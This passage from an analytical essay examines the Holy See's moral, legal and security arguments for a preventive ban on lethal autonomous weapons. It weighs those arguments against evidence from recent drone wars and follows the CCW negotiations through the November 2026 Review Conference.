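4. Therefore no machine should make that decision.

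The 2016 paper omits the third premise and moves directly from the machine's lack of empathy to the prospects for peace. It does not use human dignity to fill the gap, and the word "dignity" appears only once, in a remark about the creativity people need in situations that threaten "the human being, his dignity and the stability of societies". The 2015 paper had supplied the missing step by appealing to Levinas and the face-to-face meeting. For Levinas, the soldier feels responsible because he sees that a stranger can suffer, not because he applies a rule. If nobody meets the person who is about to die, that responsibility does not arise.

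The mission anticipated the reply that engineers could teach a machine to read faces and act kindly. It answered that empathy means being deeply touched by another's misery, and compared armed machines to psychopaths, who are insensitive to signs of suffering. The comparison is awkward because a psychopathic soldier who shoots a lawful target does not violate the laws of war.

Levinas explains what the killer loses, but explaining how the victim is wronged requires a concept like dignity, and the Holy See's later statements move toward one. In 2017 Jurkovič told the expert group that a machine can treat a person as "only a datum", no different from the other numbers it processes. Mauri traces the idea to the Catholic teaching that God created every person in his image, so that even an enemy is "another self". Secular writers reach similar conclusions on other grounds. Christof Heyns, a former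 UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote that a computer reduces the person it targets to zeros and ones. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar, appeals to Ubuntu, an African tradition in which nobody can be fully human in isolation.

Some philosophers doubt that an appeal to dignity can justify a ban. Dieter Birnbacher argued in a 2016 essay that writers on autonomous weapons stretch the concept too far, and that it makes little difference to the victim whether a person or a program chose the target. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes such weapons, argued in 2019 that many ways of dying in war are undignified, and that it is hard to show that a robot's bullet is worse than a shell from a gun crew 20 kilometres away. She advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

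The artillery example seriously weakens the argument from Levinas, because the gun crew never sees a face. Defenders can answer that somebody still chose to fire at that place and could have refused. The argument then depends on a person having made the decision, and the encounter matters only because second thoughts are most likely there. This saves the objection to autonomous weapons but makes the mission's language of faces and bodies less apt. It also implies that landmines are wrong for the same reason, since nobody decides on the particular victim. The Holy See already opposes landmines, so it can accept that implication.

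The Holy See would object to an autonomous weapon killing a combatant even if the strike met every rule on distinction, proportionality and precaution and nobody disputed who was responsible, because no human being had deliberated about that death. Arkin would not object to such a strike. Mauri builds his analysis on cases of this type. Human deliberation can spare a lawful target. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier he had in his sights, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran along a trench. The soldier was still a lawful target, and any machine would have classified him as one, because no legally relevant fact had changed.

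Mauri concedes that this is so far only a moral objection. IHL does not require soldiers to spare a lawful target out of pity.

### The Martens Clause

Mauri uses the Martens Clause to turn the objection into a legal argument. Delegates at The Hague adopted the clause in 1899 to get past a dispute over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The large powers wanted to be free to execute them, and smaller states wanted them to count as combatants. The compromise was deliberately vague, and it now appears in the Geneva Conventions and the preamble of the CCW. The Holy See first alluded to it in the debate on autonomous weapons in April 2018, when it warned that such weapons might treat as acceptable what morality and public conscience forbid. That August it named the clause and called it a "crucial regulating compass".

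In outline, Mauri argues that the Martens Clause adds the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience to established custom. These additions would be pointless if they only repeated existing law, so they must be able to bind states where treaties and custom contain no rule. Their content is universal but takes shape in history. Earlier lawyers never wrote down that a human being must decide on each killing, because no weapon could make that decision. Now that one can, Mauri concludes, the principle of humanity requires a human decision, and autonomous killing is already unlawful before any treaty prohibits it.

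Most states and many scholars do not give the clause this much power. Mauri acknowledges that the clause alone has never made a weapon illegal. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argue that it fills gaps in the law and that there is no gap here. Tyler Evans suspects that it mainly serves to frighten the public. Mauri's account of the older history gives some support to the worry about arbitrariness. A Church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, and Mauri attributes the moral horror at the weapon to a society of knights who found it intolerable that a peasant could shoot them.

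Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist on whom Mauri relies, read the clause more moderately. He thought it allows a customary rule to form with little state practice if there is an unusually strong conviction that the law requires that practice. That conviction is in dispute for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, concedes that experts and laypeople have reached no consensus. The clause is therefore more convincing as a reason to make new law, which is how most governments have used it. Mauri, who took part in the Holy See's delegation, thinks a treaty is worthwhile in any case because states are more likely to obey a written prohibition.

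His argument depends on the humanity of the target, so it does not apply to a weapon that shoots only at missiles. In its November 2026 position, the Holy See similarly singles out weapons that target people.

### Papal teaching since 2024

Popes have some influence over public conscience, which is relevant here if public conscience matters in law. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". His successor, Leo XIV, published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of Church teaching, and Leo addressed this one to everyone, Catholic or not.

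Two ideas in Leo's encyclical bear directly on killing by machine. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) recounts his warning against reducing persons to data and to targets for exploitation. The warning concerns profit as much as war, but Jurkovič made the same point to the expert group in 2017. Leo also writes that technology "is never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This strengthens the argument about responsibility, since a commander who blames the machine is then blaming the choices of particular people. When he presented the text, Leo said that AI needed to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the logic of domination and death, and that decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience.

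David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established international law. That helps its reception among lawyers, but it does not settle whether the law already forbids an accurate, otherwise lawful strike that no person decided on. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, Yuval Levin, an American political writer, objects that Leo defines AI by what it is not, which he considers too narrow and dismissive for a technology that may change the world. The mission's argument from empathy also relies on something a machine lacks, in this case a body. Levin's objection matters less there, because a machine could be more skilled than every soldier and still be unable to forgive anyone.

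## The security arguments and the request for a preventive ban

The moral and legal objections would apply even to a single autonomous weapon that killed one person. The Holy See's mission also made security arguments about what would happen if many states owned such weapons. Recent wars have provided evidence on these arguments, though mostly from human-piloted drones.

Sources still disagree on whether any army has used a LAWS in battle. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published in August, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a repost of a news report from the same month, notes that the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. The difference is probably partly one of definition, since the Red Cross's broad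 definition can include a ship's missile defences, while most people picture a machine that hunts human beings. Use is also hard to prove, because a wrecked drone may look the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

### An arms race with cheap weapons

The mission expected computing and robotics to advance so fast that the balance of forces "will quickly be broken". Each side would use the latest invention to get ahead, but another would soon follow, so no balance would last. The mission cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The editorial in the 2017 book edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi adds that states arming out of fear of each other would spend money needed for health and education.

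Such a race is under way in Ukraine, but the cause is jamming more than faster chips. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch no longer needs the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. No army at war will readily give up a gain of that size while its enemy keeps it. A person usually still picks the target, so most of these drones fall outside the mission's definition, but jamming also gives armies a reason to let the machine pick it. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross said in a joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, that a race toward greater autonomy was "already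 well underway". Both organisations want a treaty, but the effect of jamming makes their claim credible.

The claim about the balance of forces has less support. Russia and Ukraine copied each other's drones, and through 2025 neither gained a lasting superiority from them. A surprise attack on 1 June 2025 came closer to what the mission feared. Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries it had hidden inside Russia and attacked several bomber bases. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps ten were beyond repair. The cheap drones damaged part of a nuclear force with little autonomy, since pilots flew them over mobile phone networks and software was there to take over if the signal failed.

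The mission also thought that states could easily accumulate armed robots because the technology is "relatively accessible". In its 2015 paper, it had warned that low prices could lead to rapid and uncontrollable proliferation, but also that richer countries would profit most and pull further ahead. Both predictions can be true if they concern different machines. Collin Koh, a naval analyst in Singapore, argued in 2016 that cost would keep autonomous maritime systems out of reach of most states. This is plausible for large unmanned ships and submarines. But Ukraine, which had hardly any warships left after the first weeks of the invasion, sank Russian warships with remotely steered explosive boats that it built for a few hundred thousand dollars each.

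Sudan provides better evidence of how far such weapons spread. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan's airport and fuel depots for several days, and the army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting. In September a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed at least 70 people. Nobody has shown that these drones chose their own targets. The attacks do show that a force without an aircraft industry can fight with long-range drones if foreign suppliers help it, and software that adds autonomy is easier to smuggle than an aircraft.

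### Hacking, fear and trust

The mission argued that states cannot use machines with such destructive power because complex systems are vulnerable to hackers and terrorists might recover a weapon and use it. The hacking argument would also rule out modern fighter jets and air defences, which run on complex software too. Autonomy even removes one vulnerability, since a drone that needs no radio link gives an attacker no link to hijack. But it creates others, because an attacker can mislead the drone's sensors or tamper with its program before launch, and no operator may be watching when it turns the wrong way. The same fault could also affect every weapon that runs the program. Terrorists have less need to capture a munition that destroys itself on impact than to build or buy one, so the danger of terrorist use is mostly part of the problem of cheap weapons.

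The mission argued that people already anxious about nuclear, chemical and biological war would now also dread machines that decide whether they live or die. It quoted Paul VI's remark that terrible weapons "cause bad dreams" even before they claim victims. It said that remotely operated drones already had this effect, and the evidence for that has since become much stronger. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson since the previous July, and that the attacks were meant to spread terror. People stopped going outdoors unless they had to.

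But the drone operators in Kherson could see their victims on a screen. Their attacks support the mission's argument about fear, but they are also evidence against its hope that human presence restrains killing. It is unclear whether people would fear an autonomous drone more than one flown by a hostile pilot. They might fear it less because a machine cannot be cruel, or more because they could have little confidence that it would accept their surrender.

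The mission was most concerned with trust between nations. It asked whether one nation can trust another that can, "without incurring any risk", watch it constantly and strike it. The 2017 editorial gives a related reason to expect more wars, which is that a government can justify the loss of a robot to its public far more easily than the loss of a soldier. It also argues that robots would not fight only other robots, because a belligerent looks for its enemy's weak point, which is always human life, especially civilian life.

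However, a state seldom strikes without risk if its enemy can also buy drones. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have each hit targets deep inside the other's territory. The claim of risk-free attack fits best when one side is much weaker, but in those cases it applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

### The case for such weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that mutual fear can prevent war. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. An attacker facing large numbers of cheap machines might decide that an invasion would fail, and the defenders would put fewer of their soldiers in danger. The Holy See's paper said that the balance of nuclear terror "has shown its limits", but it did not explain why deterrence with conventional drones must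 fail in the same way. Such deterrence might fail because an enemy can count missiles but cannot see how good a targeting program is, so it may misjudge the force it faces. People might also have little time to correct a mistake if both forces were automated.

The other main defence of autonomous weapons is that they can be precise. In a working paper submitted before the Review Conference of November 2026, the United States argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Israel had suggested humanitarian advantages as early as 2016. The argument has some merit. A munition that recognises a tank and avoids a bus is better than an unguided shell, and a machine can abort an attack late if its makers have programmed it to.

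Israel's war in Gaza shows the limits of the argument, because accurate weapons and fast target selection protect few civilians if commanders accept many civilian deaths for each target or attack very often. The Israeli army used AI systems to help propose targets, but officers approved the strikes, so the war did not test autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on an Israeli military intelligence database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then. That would make named fighters about 17% of the dead, though the true share of fighters may be higher because the database lists only those the army could name. The army disputed the figures.

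The mission's last security argument was that, since the 1950s, advanced weapons had never resolved a conflict against determined groups that knew their terrain, nor had they stopped terrorists who used crude methods and were ready to die. Vietnam and Afghanistan support this, and so does Gaza, where Hamas still had armed men when a ceasefire began in October 2025 after two years of bombardment. The campaign against the Islamic State is a counterexample, since by 2019 local troops with American and allied air support had retaken all the group's territory in Iraq and Syria. The group survived underground, so the mission could reply that the campaign did not bring peace.

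If the claim is true, it counts against stealth bombers and satellite-guided bombs as much as against LAWS. The mission partly admitted this when it wrote that technologically powerful weapons, "robotized or not", would not win the fight for justice and human rights. The argument therefore supports spending less on advanced arms in general, but it gives no reason to single out autonomous ones for a treaty. The mission also assumed that terrorism, urban warfare and asymmetric conflicts were now the typical forms of war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set two large regular armies against each other, and a drone that hits its target more often is useful to them even if it cannot bring peace.

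### The request and its precedents

Near its end, the paper asks states to be "cautious about the research and development of LAWS" and asks the CCW for "a courageous decision of prohibiting" them, as the CCW had done with other weapons. Archbishop Jurkovič repeated both sentences almost word for word in his speech of 11 April 2016, which Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* carries in full. But he described the aim as a ban on the "development and use" of LAWS, which goes further than the paper. Banning development is inconsistent with merely being cautious about it, unless the caution applies to earlier research.

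In the speech, Jurkovič also observed that states had mostly restricted weapons only after "grave human tragedies", and named nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and antipersonnel landmines. He said prevention was the only way out of the race between military technology and attempts to defend IHL. Landmines and cluster munitions fit this pattern well, since both had killed and maimed civilians for decades before states banned them in 1997 and 2008 respectively.

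Chemical weapons are a poor comparison, because an early ban on them failed. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban didn't cover other ways of delivering gas, and at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders. Both sides were soon using gas shells as well. An early ban can therefore fail if its text is narrow and the weapon looks useful.

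The Holy See's best precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Jurkovič did not name but Tomasi had cited in 2014. States adopted it before such lasers were in regular use, and it had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the Review Conference. A ban on LAWS would also be preventive, and many people find both weapons repugnant, even if an army uses them lawfully.

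LAWS differ from blinding lasers more than they resemble them. The laser protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies lost little by it because they kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Doctors can also recognise the injury. LAWS are useful in many kinds of fighting, and a wound doesn't show whether a human decided to attack. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would be a closer parallel to the laser protocol, since armies could then keep their automatic missile defences. The Holy See's position of November 2026 moved in that direction.

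#### What the request leaves out

The mission offered no treaty text. It did not say whether a state could possess lethal autonomous weapons for testing, or what should happen to weapons that can switch between supervised and autonomous modes. Such omissions were normal while states were still exchanging views.

Verification is harder, because a software update could let a drone that a person flies today choose its own targets tomorrow. Inspectors would learn little from counting drones. They would need access to the code and to records of past attacks, which armies guard closely. The laser protocol has no inspectors and relies on reputation and on each army's interest in sparing its own soldiers. That may be enough for a weapon of modest value, but the mission's arms-race argument makes verification more important. If the mission was right that a technical lead can quickly upset the balance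 of forces, a state that cheated would gain a great deal, and its rivals would want proof that it was complying.

The mission also did not say what its supporters should do if major powers refused a ban. They could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such treaties can shame states that stay out, but they are under strain. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Inside the CCW, Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8, which allows one or more states to propose a protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agrees, currently at least 65, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority could therefore begin negotiations despite objections, but the objectors would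 not have to join the resulting protocol.

### The answer from Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017 and has advanced mostly through small changes to its mandate. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, said this fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. In 2023 the parties asked instead for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

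Procedure took up much of the time between sessions. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, recounts that the November 2024 annual meeting of the treaty's parties had to continue informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. Delegates shortened the next annual meeting to avoid a similar dispute, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

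Support for a treaty grew nonetheless. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the 2026 Review Conference, 98 states wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Fourteen states had called for a preventive ban in April 2016, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 98, because many of the 98 want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

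Votes in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, have been similar. In December 2025 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Pope Leo XIV made his own appeal in October 2026. On 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text urging the parties to go on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

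The experts had adopted their report on 4 September. It says that weapons must operate under a responsible human chain of command, with suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and that people should be able to deactivate them where feasible. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The limits on area and the ability to deactivate weapons resemble a weaker form of the Holy See's 2016 test for control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations but thought it understated the group's progress. The Red Cross pointed out that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit. A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but is not in the final text.

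The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The proposals before it differed most on what the experts should produce and how soon:

| | To be produced | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
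| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of unsettled legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. Decisions required consensus, however, so the objectors could block it. On Friday night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" in stages. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three on Saturday 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

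The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but the experts must now elaborate a complete instrument. Earlier mandates required possible measures and then elements. The final document, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, requires the experts to set out how IHL applies to LAWS and to consider whether the law needs further development. According to 日本時事新聞, their 2028 report must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus.

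The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a more concrete task but the parties still have not promised to prohibit anything. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027, almost eleven years after the Holy See asked for a decision.
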